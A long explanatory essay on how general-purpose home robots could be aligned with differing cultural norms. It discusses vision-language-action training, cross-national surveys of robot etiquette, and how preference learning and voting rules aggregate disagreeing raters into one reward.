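# One robot, many societies: cultural norms and the value alignment of general-purpose robots

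## What a robot needs to behave acceptably in more than one society

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many tasks in ordinary places such as homes, and is controlled by a learned model rather than a program written for one task. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same robot, with the same trained model, in two countries. In a flat in each country, a bathroom pipe bursts while someone is inside with the door shut, and the robot's microphones pick up the noise. The robot could open the door at once and close the valve, knock and wait, call out from the corridor, or fetch another member of the household. Water is spreading, and the person inside may be undressed, or may have slipped and hit their head. The two households may disagree about what the robot should do, and researchers have surveyed Americans and Chinese about a similar case to find out how much they differ.

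A norm is a rule of conduct that most members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. Knocking before entering an occupied bathroom is a norm, and a guest who walks straight in breaks it even in a household where nobody much minds. By this definition, no society has norms for home robots yet, because hardly anyone lives with one. People can only carry over what they expect of a guest, a plumber, a nurse or a washing machine, and those expectations differ. For example, a plumber would shout and go in, while people don't need privacy from a washing machine because it has no cameras.

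A culture is the norms, values and practices that a group shares. Most studies of robots and culture use nationality or self-described ethnicity as a proxy for it, since both are easy to record. Nationality is a crude measure because people who share one may live in a city or a village and be devout or secular. Even in the same home, a grandmother and grandson may disagree about locking the bathroom door. A family that has moved abroad may keep the manners of one country while living under the laws of another. A difference between two national averages can therefore be real and still be a poor guide to what a particular household expects.

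Value alignment means making an AI system act as the people it affects would want or have good reason to accept. Cultural interoperability is the ability of one robot system to behave acceptably in societies with different norms without being rebuilt for each. The robot might knock before entering in one country and enter without knocking in another, or it might act in a single way that households in both countries find acceptable.

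Engineers have made progress on the related problem of moving one model between robot bodies. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used one trained model to control a two-armed table robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid, with no extra training for each. The team's tests varied the look of the scene, the wording and language of the instruction, the movement and the task, but not the customs of the household.

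### What the robots can do so far

The burst pipe is well beyond what current tests cover. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research institute Epoch AI, examined six household tasks in February 2026. It rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as validated in the laboratory, and rated cooking, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash lower. In September the American company Figure announced that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, against 9% for a version trained without its dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and the results are the company's own. All of these tests score whether a robot completes a task with objects, such as folding a towel, but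 not whether it should have been in the room.

Sales of home humanoids are only beginning. 1X (2026), a Californian manufacturer, announced in April that its factory had started full-scale production of NEO, its home humanoid, and that it planned to ship the first robots to American homes in 2026. Other markets are to follow from 2027, according to Salvador. Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026) summarises an interview in which the co-president of Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, said the company may consider home use for its humanoid one to two years after a successful start in commercial settings. Using one home robot in many societies is therefore still mostly a plan, and the evidence on what people accept from such machines comes mainly from surveys, games and small trials.

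### How engineers train the model, and where norms enter or go missing

The model in such a robot is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026) reviewed 89 works on these models in *Vision-Language-Action Models* and report that most of the models take in only current camera images, an instruction and often current readings from the robot's joints. The noise of the pipe would therefore have to reach the model by another route, perhaps as a written instruction from a second program. A model that receives only the current frame also cannot follow the rule "Knock, and go in if nobody answers" unaided, because the rule depends on what happened ten seconds ago.

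Some systems use two programs. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a planner that handles the conversation with the user and splits a job into steps, and an action model that turns each step into movement. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. Some norms would apply to the planner and others to the action model. Whether to enter a bathroom is a planning decision, which developers can influence with written text. The action model controls how fast the door opens and how near the robot stands to a wet and startled person, and written text probably has less influence on it.

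Before it controls any robot, the network learns to connect pictures and words using captioned images, text and video from the web. It learns what a bathroom is, and presumably something about how people behave around one. But the web documents some societies much more fully than others, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that this stage exposes the model to the biases and misinformation in its sources. It is also unclear how much of this social knowledge carries over into the robot's movements. Kadam and Parsa describe an experiment on π0.5, a household model from the company Physical Intelligence, in which the developers removed one kind of training data at a time. Web data mainly helped with objects that the robot data lacked, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. The experiment tested chores, and the results for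 manners could be better or worse.

Later training can also damage what a model learned from the web. Attaching an untrained movement module to a pretrained model can harm the model's grasp of meaning. Engineers can now counter this by keeping the new module's corrections from changing the older part. Without this remedy, a model could lose a half-learned rule about closed doors, and nobody would notice because the robot would still fold towels.

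Next, the model learns from demonstrations through behaviour cloning. Human operators steer robots by remote control through many tasks, and engineers adjust the network until it gives a high probability to the movement the operator made at each moment. π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. A model trained this way also learns the operators' habits. It will tend to knock before opening doors if the operators did, but the data will contain no knocking to copy if they worked in empty laboratories with nobody behind the door.

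Companies now add video of people doing ordinary tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app for collecting such video, with 264,000 downloads across 108 countries, and presents each contributor's idiosyncratic way of completing a task as a strength. The downloads are spread widely, but the number of countries does not show how many hours of video came from each.

Broad training data does not by itself keep local habits apart, either. Suppose some people in the data knock before entering and others walk straight in. A model that outputs one best movement may produce the more common habit or a useless blend of the two. Newer designs can represent several ways of acting in the same situation, but without a cue to where the robot is, they will pick among them more or less by chance. Engineers can supply cues through labels. Those that Kadam and Parsa describe identify the robot, dataset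 or camera an example came from, or rate how good the attempt was. A label for the society could work the same way, though it is not among the ones they list. If developers simply filled in the country, the label would be as crude as nationality.

After the demonstrations, engineers adapt the model to a particular robot and try to improve it, usually with further demonstrations on that machine. Some developers then let the robot practise and score the results. This requires a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a number. Training steers the system towards a high total. Suppose closing the valve earns 10 points and walking in on someone loses 6. The robot then goes in, but if walking in on someone loses 15 points, it stays in the corridor.

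For many chores the scoring is uncontroversial. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and interventions by human experts. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures. People in most places would agree on what a folded shirt looks like, but they may well disagree on the 6 or the 15.

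Preference learning, a common way to get such numbers from people who could not state them, fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Raters might watch a clip of the robot knocking and another of it walking in without knocking, and pick the better one. Engineers then look for numbers that give higher scores to the behaviours raters tended to pick, and train the robot on those numbers. The result depends on who the raters were. If the reward function has no input for the society, it must also assign the same number to entering without knocking in both flats, however differently raters in the two countries chose.

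Every system trained in these ways acquires a learned objective, a standard of good behaviour drawn from data. A reward function makes that standard explicit, while behaviour cloning leaves it implicit by treating whatever resembles the demonstrations as good conduct. An implicit standard is harder to check for local bias because there is no number to look up. Developers can also put a robot constitution, a list of rules in plain language, in the model's prompt without changing its training.

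A robot's training may continue after it is sold, and it can then pick up manners from people in one particular country. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on NEO, explains that an owner can book a 1X employee to steer the robot remotely through a job it cannot yet do alone. These employees work in the United States, and their sessions help to train the underlying model, although owners may decline to share data. If 1X keeps this arrangement when it starts selling abroad, robots in other countries will have learned some of their habits from operators in America.

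### What a body adds

A chatbot already has trouble with local norms. It can be too familiar or assume the user celebrates a holiday they don't, but its mistakes stay on the screen, and the user can close the chat.

A home robot moves through private rooms. NEO's owner can mark a room such as the bathroom as forbidden, and the robot then never goes in, even to clean. This protects privacy, but it also means that if a pipe bursts in there, the valve stays open until a person arrives. The decision is also the owner's, and the owner may not be the person using the room.

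The robot also records people who never agreed to it. During a remote session, the 1X employee sees the home through cameras in NEO's head, at about an adult's eye height. To protect privacy, 1X requires the owner to schedule the session and admit the operator, changes the colour of lights on the robot's head while the operator is connected, and promises to blur people in the picture. SMARTmania points out that letters on the table would still be visible. Only the owner has to consent, and a visiting neighbour or a child's friend may not know what the coloured lights mean.

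A robot also has to follow norms about touch. To help an old man out of the bath, it has to hold him, and families have firm views about who may hold whom, and where. Safety engineering covers part of this. The planner that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 is better than its predecessors at detecting people nearby and stopping the robot safely when someone comes too close, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. That reduces the danger of a collision, but someone who is undressed can still find the robot's presence intolerable, even when it is standing still.

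Finally, a robot cannot take back a physical action. Li and colleagues contrast robots with text systems, noting that a content filter cannot correct a movement after the fact and that checking beforehand takes time, which may make even a correct decision useless in a fast-moving situation. The harm can be a loss of privacy as well as an injury. If the robot opens the door on someone who is undressed, that person has been seen even if the robot then withdraws and apologises.

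### Expected behaviour and justified behaviour

What people in a society expect of a robot is a separate question from whether the robot ought to comply, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

Researchers can use surveys and experiments to measure how people expect a robot to behave, although people may not be able to predict how they would feel about a machine they have never owned. Showing that the behaviour is justified also requires an argument, which should consider expectations because people rely on them. For example, someone who undresses behind a closed door relies on others to knock, and a robot that enters without knocking wrongs that person, even if the society could just as well have chosen a different signal. It is also fair to ask what right a foreign manufacturer has to overrule a household's customs.

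Still, a majority can expect things that it should not get. Suppose most people in some country expected a home robot to obey the husband whenever he and his wife disagree, or to tell its owner what the live-in carer does in her own room. A developer who trained a robot on survey answers like these would have captured the norm accurately, but the wife and the carer would have no good reason to accept the result. Value alignment, as defined above, concerns everyone the system affects, and neither the buyer nor the average respondent can represent all of them.

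A robot that follows survey answers about bathrooms can also fail the person it is supposed to protect. Most people in one country might say that a robot must never enter while someone is inside, but a robot that obeyed this rule would leave a person lying unconscious in rising water. Many of those respondents would probably make an exception if someone described that case to them. Some of the disagreement between countries may therefore come from how each group pictures the scene, and a more exact question would remove it. The rest would be a real difference in how much people value privacy against safety, which would remain however the question was worded.

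## Privacy against safety: a survey of Americans and Chinese

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in the United States and China about a case much like the burst pipe. They describe their study, *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, as the first to ask people in more than one culture which norms a home robot should put first when it cannot follow them all. They discarded unfinished, careless and implausibly fast submissions, which left answers from 301 Americans and 435 Chinese.

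Each participant read 15 illustrated scenarios. Each scenario gave two or three possible robot responses, for a total of 39. Participants rated each response separately from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so someone could agree with both knocking and walking in, or with neither.

The researchers also varied details of the scenarios at random. In the bathroom case, some participants read that a pipe had burst and others that a fire had broken out. Because chance decided who read which version, a difference between the two groups' ratings is good evidence that the detail mattered.

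The paper covers only the six of the 15 scenarios that Li and colleagues picked as the most informative. The other nine may well have produced smaller differences between the countries, so these six probably exaggerate how far Americans and Chinese disagree.

### The bathroom door

In this scenario, an emergency starts while the owner is in the bathroom, and the robot can enter at once or knock first. Americans rated entering at once 5.35 on average and knocking first 4.32. Chinese respondents rated entering at once 4.56 and knocking first 4.79. Li and colleagues conclude that Americans want the robot to enter at once, while Chinese people want it to knock first even in an emergency.

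The conclusion about Americans is well supported, since their averages for the two responses are a full point apart. The conclusion about Chinese participants depends on a gap of only 0.23. Li and colleagues tested for differences between the countries and found them on both responses, but they report no test of whether Chinese participants preferred knocking to entering.

A formula from Lakens (2013), *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, allows a rough check of whether the Chinese gap could be due to chance. The result depends on the correlation between each person's two ratings, which the survey paper does not report. If the ratings were uncorrelated, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100, which misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The gap would meet the threshold only if people who rated entering highly also tended to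 rate knocking highly (a correlation above about 0.15). The opposite seems more likely, because someone who wants the robot to enter without knocking has little reason to want it to knock. The American gap meets the threshold easily whatever the correlation. It is therefore safer to say that Americans favoured entering and that Chinese participants, on average, had no clear preference.

The kind of emergency mattered more than the country. Li and colleagues measure the size of each difference with a statistic called partial eta squared:

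partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Country accounted for 3.9% of the variation in ratings of entering at once, with variation measured as the sum of the ratings' squared distances from an average. Country was the only factor in that analysis, so the other 96% of the variation was among people from the same country. The figure for fire versus burst pipe was 10.3%, and participants were more willing to have the robot enter at once during a fire. Lakens quotes benchmarks of 1% for a small effect, 6% for a medium one and 14% for a large one, but warns that they are arbitrary.

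Lakens also describes a more intuitive measure, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the other. For entering at once, an American would give a higher rating than a Chinese participant about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The ratio between the 10.3% and the 3.9% is inexact because they come from separate analyses, and it is unclear from the paper whether the larger figure describes the ratings of entering alone or the preference for entering over knocking. The result for the emergency is also more secure than the result for country, because the researchers could randomly assign people to a fire or a burst pipe but not to a country.

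For a robot's designers, making sure it can tell a fire from a leak is therefore at least as important as making sure it knows which country it is in. The paper's text does not give each country's average for each emergency, so it is unclear whether Chinese participants wanted the robot to knock during a fire.

### Hallways, outfits, allergies and errands

American and Chinese ratings also differed clearly in four of the other scenarios. The table gives average ratings from Li and colleagues, with partial eta squared for country in the last column.

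| Scenario | Robot's response | US | China | Country effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom emergency | Enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Person on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| | Move aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |
| Opinion of an outfit | Judge honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| | Judge tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
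| Guest with a possible allergy | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| | Take no action | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |
| Grocery order with details missing | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 | 5.2% |
| | Look in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 | 3.7% |

In the hallway scenario, a robot that has learned to keep right meets someone coming towards it on the same side. Both groups wanted the robot to give way, and both were less willing to have it hold its course if the person was elderly or disabled. The countries differed most over the option of moving aside "to accommodate" the person. But the questionnaire also offered moving aside for the person's safety, which is the same movement for a different reason. A developer who only has to decide where the robot goes can therefore ignore much of this difference.

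In the outfit scenario, Americans preferred honesty and Chinese participants preferred tact, so a developer who averaged the groups would get the answer wrong for one of them. The Chinese preference also depended on whose outfit it was. Chinese participants rated honesty 4.16 when the robot was judging its owner and 4.20 for a friend, but 5.61 for a stranger, which is higher than the American average. For Americans, the relationship made no significant difference. A robot that was always tactful in China would therefore please its owner's friends but treat strangers in a way that most Chinese participants did not favour.

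The allergy scenario produced by far the largest gap in the paper. The robot overhears a conversation at dinner and works out that a guest may be allergic to the dish. Both groups thought it best to tell the owner discreetly, but Americans rated keeping quiet out of good manners 1.66 on average, while Chinese participants rated it 4.21. Li and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously.

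If that is right, the two groups disagree mainly about how dangerous an allergy is, and much less about whether manners matter more than a guest's health. In that case, a robot sold in China should not copy the Chinese participants' rating, because an allergic guest is in the same danger in either country. Li and colleagues did not test their explanation, which they could have done by asking participants how much harm they expected the dish to do.

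In the grocery scenario, both groups wanted the robot to ask when it lacked a detail such as the preferred method of payment, but Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to let it search the owner's purchase history. Chinese participants had been more protective of privacy at the bathroom door, so a single privacy setting for each country would be wrong in one of these cases.

In the sixth scenario, the robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible, and an investigator wants evidence. Across both countries, participants preferred that the robot hand over evidence only on the owner's instruction. This option received an average rating of 5.40, compared with 4.71 for always telling the truth and 3.95 for giving evidence only when it helped the owner. Americans rated telling the truth at 4.70 when the owner was not responsible and 3.99 when the owner was.

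Li and colleagues write in their discussion that Americans gave higher ratings to responses such as "always tell the truth". Their figures for this scenario suggest the opposite. Both American averages are below the average for the whole sample, so the Chinese average must be above it. Participants also answered as owners, and someone injured in the accident might well have rated the options differently.

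Li and colleagues explain the pattern with two ideas from cross-cultural psychology. Tight cultures have strong norms and punish people who break them, while loose cultures tolerate more deviation. In face cultures, a person's worth depends on the regard of others, while in dignity cultures it depends more on the individual. On this account, China is tight and concerned with face, which fits the findings on knocking, the hallway and tact. The researchers advise developers to give social norms more weight in a robot for Chinese users in cases like the first two. That may be reasonable, but a comparison of two countries cannot show that tightness is the cause, because the United States and China differ in many other ways.

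### Sampling, scales and imaginary robots

The participants were not representative of their countries' populations. Li and colleagues recruited the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the Chinese through a similar service, and paid each person a dollar for about 15 minutes. People who earn money this way are presumably comfortable with technology. The Americans were 40.6 years old on average and the Chinese 30.9, and few of the Chinese can have been much over 50. The survey therefore tells us little about what older Chinese people want, although they are among the most likely to need a robot's help at home.

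Women made up about 51% of the American group and 64% of the Chinese group. The comparisons between countries do not adjust for age or gender, so some of the apparent cultural difference could come from either. Gender cannot explain much of the difference in the bathroom scenario. Because the share of women differed by only 13 percentage points, gender could explain the whole difference only if men's and women's ratings of entering at once were more than six points apart, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7. Age alone could explain it only if the rating rose by about 0.8 of a point for every ten years of age, which would be remarkably steep. Still, both could have contributed, and they could matter more in the other scenarios.

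People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Harzing's (2017) summary of her research across 26 countries, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, reports that respondents in China often chose the middle of the scale and seldom the ends. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* analyzed high-school students' answers on 57 seven-point scales and found that American students used the extremes more, while students in Taiwan and Japan used the midpoint more. These differences were small, however, and generally did not alter comparisons of averages.

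A habit of answering near the middle of the scale pulls an average towards 4. This could explain part of the difference on entering at once, where the Chinese average is closer to 4 than the American one, but not the difference on knocking, where it is further away. A general tendency to agree cannot explain the difference on knocking either, because it would raise both Chinese ratings, and only one is higher than the American rating. Harzing found that asking people to rank the options removes these distortions completely, so a repeat of the survey should use ranking.

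The survey participants had to imagine the robot they were rating, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 Americans about home robots in 2024 and found that about half did not know the term "social robot". Most explained it by comparison with familiar products such as Amazon's Alexa or ChatGPT. Their worries about privacy and security varied widely with the robot's purpose. The interviewers had even told them, falsely, that a company was developing the robot, to make it seem real.

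If participants imagine the robot based on devices they already own, an American and a Chinese participant may give different ratings because they are picturing different machines. Their ratings could also change after living with a robot.

### Germany and Japan, 2026

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, avoids the problem of age and gender because its two groups were closely similar in both. It surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Participants saw one still image of a cleaning robot about a metre high, read a description of meeting it in public, and rated their acceptance of such robots in their city from 1 to 7.

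Germans averaged 5.74 and Japanese 5.44. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4.5 times in 100, which is just within the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers compared the countries on 21 measures. Both groups averaged 5.04 on a scale for social norms about such robots. Japanese participants reported more fear and a stronger sense of threat, which doesn't fit Japan's reputation for enthusiasm about robots.

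Differences in how people use rating scales may also explain part of this result. In Harzing's research, Japanese respondents chose the midpoint more often than those from any of the other 25 countries. This habit would pull Japanese averages toward 4, and their averages for acceptance, fear, disgust and threat are all closer to 4 than the German ones. But it does not explain why Japanese participants expected to enjoy the robot more, since their average on that measure is further from 4 than the German one.

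Zeng and colleagues then used an algorithm to estimate which attitudes led to acceptance. Social norms had a direct effect of the same size in both countries. Among Germans, finding the robot useful and being interested in it also raised acceptance, while anger lowered it. Among Japanese participants, trust and surprise raised acceptance and fear lowered it. These links are hypotheses for an experiment to test, because the algorithm infers cause and effect from answers given on a single occasion, and the researchers instructed it to treat acceptance as the final effect. If the links hold up, a manufacturer could win similar acceptance in both countries but lose it for different reasons, perhaps because Germans found the robot useless or Japanese people found it frightening.

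The study cannot confirm or contradict the American and Chinese results, because it is about whether people will tolerate a robot in a public place. Someone who is happy to share a railway station with a cleaning robot may still not want one in the bathroom.

### Who takes part in the research

Both comparisons involve large, industrialised countries, and research on human-robot interaction focuses heavily on such places. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's leading conference between 2006 and 2022. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the people who most often take part in research on human behaviour.

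Only 259 of the studies reported a location. Some listed several countries, which gave 272 locations in all, about three quarters of them in Western countries. The United States accounted for 112 and Japan for 42, while China and India had one each. Even fewer papers reported participants' nationality. Among the participants whose nationality Seaborn and colleagues could count, 79% came from Western countries.

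The review covers one conference, and its search left out papers with the word "survey" in the abstract, so it probably missed work like that of Li and colleagues. Researchers in China may also publish elsewhere. Even so, the imbalance is large. The review counted 6,363 participants known to be American, 228 Chinese and 171 Indian, and fewer than 100 each from Brazil, Egypt and Nigeria. A manufacturer planning to sell a home robot in Lagos or Cairo would find very little in these studies about when the robot should knock before entering a room.

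## Merging two societies' preferences into one reward

A manufacturer with one model and two markets could average the two groups' ratings and have the robot take whichever action scores higher. For the bathroom emergency, the arithmetic is short. On average, Americans rated entering at once 1.03 points above knocking, and Chinese participants rated it 0.23 points below. If each country counts equally, entering wins by

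(1.03 − 0.23) ÷ 2 = 0.40 points

and the robot walks in unannounced in both countries. Knocking wins only if the American weight falls below about 18%, the point at which 1.03 times the American weight equals 0.23 times the Chinese weight.

Reasonable people could choose very different weights. Counting every respondent once gives the Americans 41% of the weight and puts entering ahead by 0.29. Weighting by population, with roughly 340 million Americans and 1.4 billion Chinese, gives the Americans just under 20% and produces a near tie. A company that weighted by customers and sold first in the United States would start with an American weight close to 100%. Which of these is fair can't be determined from the ratings. The 18% threshold is also uncertain, because the Chinese gap may be due to chance. If Chinese people are in fact indifferent, the robot would not knock at any American weight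 above zero.

Ratings also measure agreement, not utility, which is how good or bad an outcome is for a person. A rating of 2 means that someone disagrees with a statement about a robot. Someone who would be mildly annoyed by the robot's entrance and someone who would feel humiliated for weeks might both choose 2, and the scale stops at 1 however bad the experience would be. Because the 0.40 measures agreement, the benefit to the people in the two flats could be larger, smaller or negative.

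The averages also don't show how much people within each country disagree. In the data from Li and colleagues, individual ratings of both options typically lay nearly two points from the national average. If the ratings followed a bell curve and each person's two ratings were unrelated, about 65% of the American participants and 47% of the Chinese participants would have preferred entering. This rough estimate suggests that about a third of the Americans and almost half of the Chinese would prefer the option with the lower average rating in their own country.

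### From choices to a reward

Preference learning avoids rating scales by starting from choices between two behaviours. To turn the choices into a reward, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person picks A over B:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(utility of A − utility of B))

If the two utilities are equal, the person picks each option half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, 99.3% of the time. Engineers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With only two options, they look for the gap between the rewards that reproduces the share of people who chose each option.

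This works well if all raters want the same thing and merely make mistakes. Now take an invented case in which they don't. For 70% of raters, the robot's entering is better than its knocking by 1. For the other 30% it is worse by 5, perhaps because they would be mortified to be seen undressed. The average utility of entering, compared with knocking, is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

so on average people are better off if the robot knocks. The expected share of choices for entering is

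0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

or about 51.4%. The gap that reproduces this share is +0.055, so the fitted reward favours entering.

The error arises partly because the data do not record who made each choice. If every rater preferred entering by only 0.055, the choices would look the same, and entering would be the right answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on merging people's feedback, shows that populations with different average utilities can produce identical choices even when there are only two options.

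Choice rates also barely change as a strong preference gets stronger. Someone who loses 5 units of utility when the robot enters already picks knocking 99.3% of the time. If that loss grew to 50, the overall share of choices for entering would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%, while the average utility of entering would fall from −0.8 to −14.3. Entering would still have the higher fitted reward.

More data would only make the wrong answer more certain. In a sample of 1,000 choices, knocking would come out ahead by chance about 20% of the time. In a sample of 10,000, that would fall to about 0.3%.

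Later training can turn a reward gap as small as 0.055 into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, training multiplies the odds of each behaviour by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, and developers set how strongly the reward affects behaviour. If the robot starts out entering half the time, a setting of 1 raises this to 51.4% and a setting of 50 raises it to 94%.

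A developer who fits a reward in the usual way adopts something close to majority rule without deciding to, in a case where the minority may have much more at stake. Majority rule is a respectable principle, and it would have the robot enter because 70% of people prefer that. The −0.8 also depends on a contested assumption, that one person's loss can be weighed against other people's gains.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how bad this can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. As in the invented case, they give each rater a separate Bradley-Terry model, and they describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user". Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained system's average utility. To apply it here, we can put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a gap of 5 spans the full scale. Suppose the 70% put knocking at 0 and entering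 at 0.2, and the 30% put knocking at 1 and entering at 0. Always knocking then gives an average of 0.30 and always entering gives 0.14, so if the trained system always enters, the distortion is about 2.1.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if people choose as consistently as in this example and each supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback matches that limit, while ordinary reward fitting can do worse. Nash learning looks for behaviour that no alternative beats on average in direct comparisons, without fitting a reward. With only two options, however, it picks the one chosen more often, so in the invented case it too would send the robot through the door.

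Asking each person twice would reveal more. In the invented population, 37% of people would choose entering both times, but only 26% would if everyone had the same slight preference for it. A developer could infer from the difference that the raters' preferences differ, provided people thought afresh the second time. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, reveal how the different types of rater are distributed. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

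A developer could instead go back to ratings, which record some strength of feeling. Ranking avoids cultural differences in how people use rating scales but discards intensity, so a survey meant to train a robot would probably need both ratings and rankings.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what preference learning does in general when the reward's inputs leave out something that influences raters' choices. They call this hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, income or country, or the standard the rater had in mind.

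One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. The company asks customers whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. The majority gains a little, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

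They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward, preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. With two options, the rule picks the one with more votes, as in the invented case, but with three the result can be more surprising.

Suppose the robot can also call out from the corridor, and that every rater chooses consistently. Sixty percent of the raters rank entering first, knocking second and calling out last. The other 40% rank knocking first, calling out second and entering last.

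| Option | Preferred to entering | Preferred to knocking | Preferred to calling out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Knock and wait | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Call out from the corridor | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Entering beats each alternative by 60 to 40, but knocking has the highest average, so the fitted reward favours knocking. If the developer had never filmed the robot calling out, an option that nobody puts first, the robot would have learned to enter instead.

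This matters in practice because developers choose which clips to show. Halpern and colleagues discuss the problem for chatbots, whose candidate answers often include many rewordings of the same thing. Adding near-copies can change the learned rewards. They describe a fix that gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but someone must first decide which options count as similar. For a robot, filming several versions of a polite knock and only one of walking in without knocking could skew the learned reward in the same way.

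A small change in how developers prepare the data can also reverse the outcome. Some developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In the table, entering wins both of its contests, so the same raters would get a robot that walks in. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every such training objective contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one.

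An advantage of the Borda count for a robot that must be acceptable in several societies is that it tends to favour options that most people find tolerable over options that some love and others hate. But raters can manipulate it. If the 60% who want the robot to enter falsely claimed to prefer calling out to knocking, knocking's average would fall to 40% and entering would win. Raters with a stake in the outcome, such as a manufacturer's customers, would have a reason to do this.

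Hidden context doesn't always cause harm, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks options by average utility if disagreement follows the same pattern for every option. In the American and Chinese survey, ratings of entering and knocking were about equally spread out, so merging those people's choices might do less harm than in the invented case. But a scale that stops at 1 would hide the extreme losses that cause the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover average utilities from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data.

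### What Arrow's theorem adds

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid all of these difficulties. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. A reasonable rule should rank A above B if everybody does. It should rank A against B using only how people rank those two, so that their views on calling out from the corridor cannot affect the choice between entering and knocking. No single person should dictate the result. Arrow showed that, with three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions.

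Majority voting fails because it can produce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank the options, from best to worst, as entering, knocking, calling out; a third rank them as knocking, calling out, entering; and a third rank them as calling out, entering, knocking. Two thirds then prefer entering to knocking, two thirds prefer knocking to calling out, and two thirds prefer calling out to entering. No single set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because the reward for entering would have to be both higher and lower than the reward for calling out.

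How often this would happen is uncertain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of raters grows. That overstates the risk for a choice among three actions. Even if every possible ranking were equally common, the chance of a cycle would level off at about 9% as more people took part.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, because majority rule then meets all of his conditions. There is no third option to affect the ranking or create a cycle. The theorem therefore does not explain the invented case with entering and knocking. The reward favours the worse option there because anonymous choices lose information about who cares and how much, and a better way of counting the same choices would not recover it. Arrow's theorem also assumes that only rankings are available.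 A developer who could measure and compare people's utilities could add them up instead.

A real reward function must also score many scenes with one set of adjustable numbers, so changing its score for one scene affects its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward limited in this way can rank A below B even when every rater prefers A. Americans and Chinese could therefore agree about some household matter and still get a robot that does the opposite of what they want. The proof does not estimate how often this happens.

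### A reward for each place or group

The obvious alternative to merging is a conditional reward, which takes the country or group as an extra input and can score the same action differently in each. If a label perfectly separated the 70% from the 30% in the invented case, the robot could enter for the first group and knock for the second. Average utility would then be 0.7, compared with 0 for always knocking and −0.8 for always entering.

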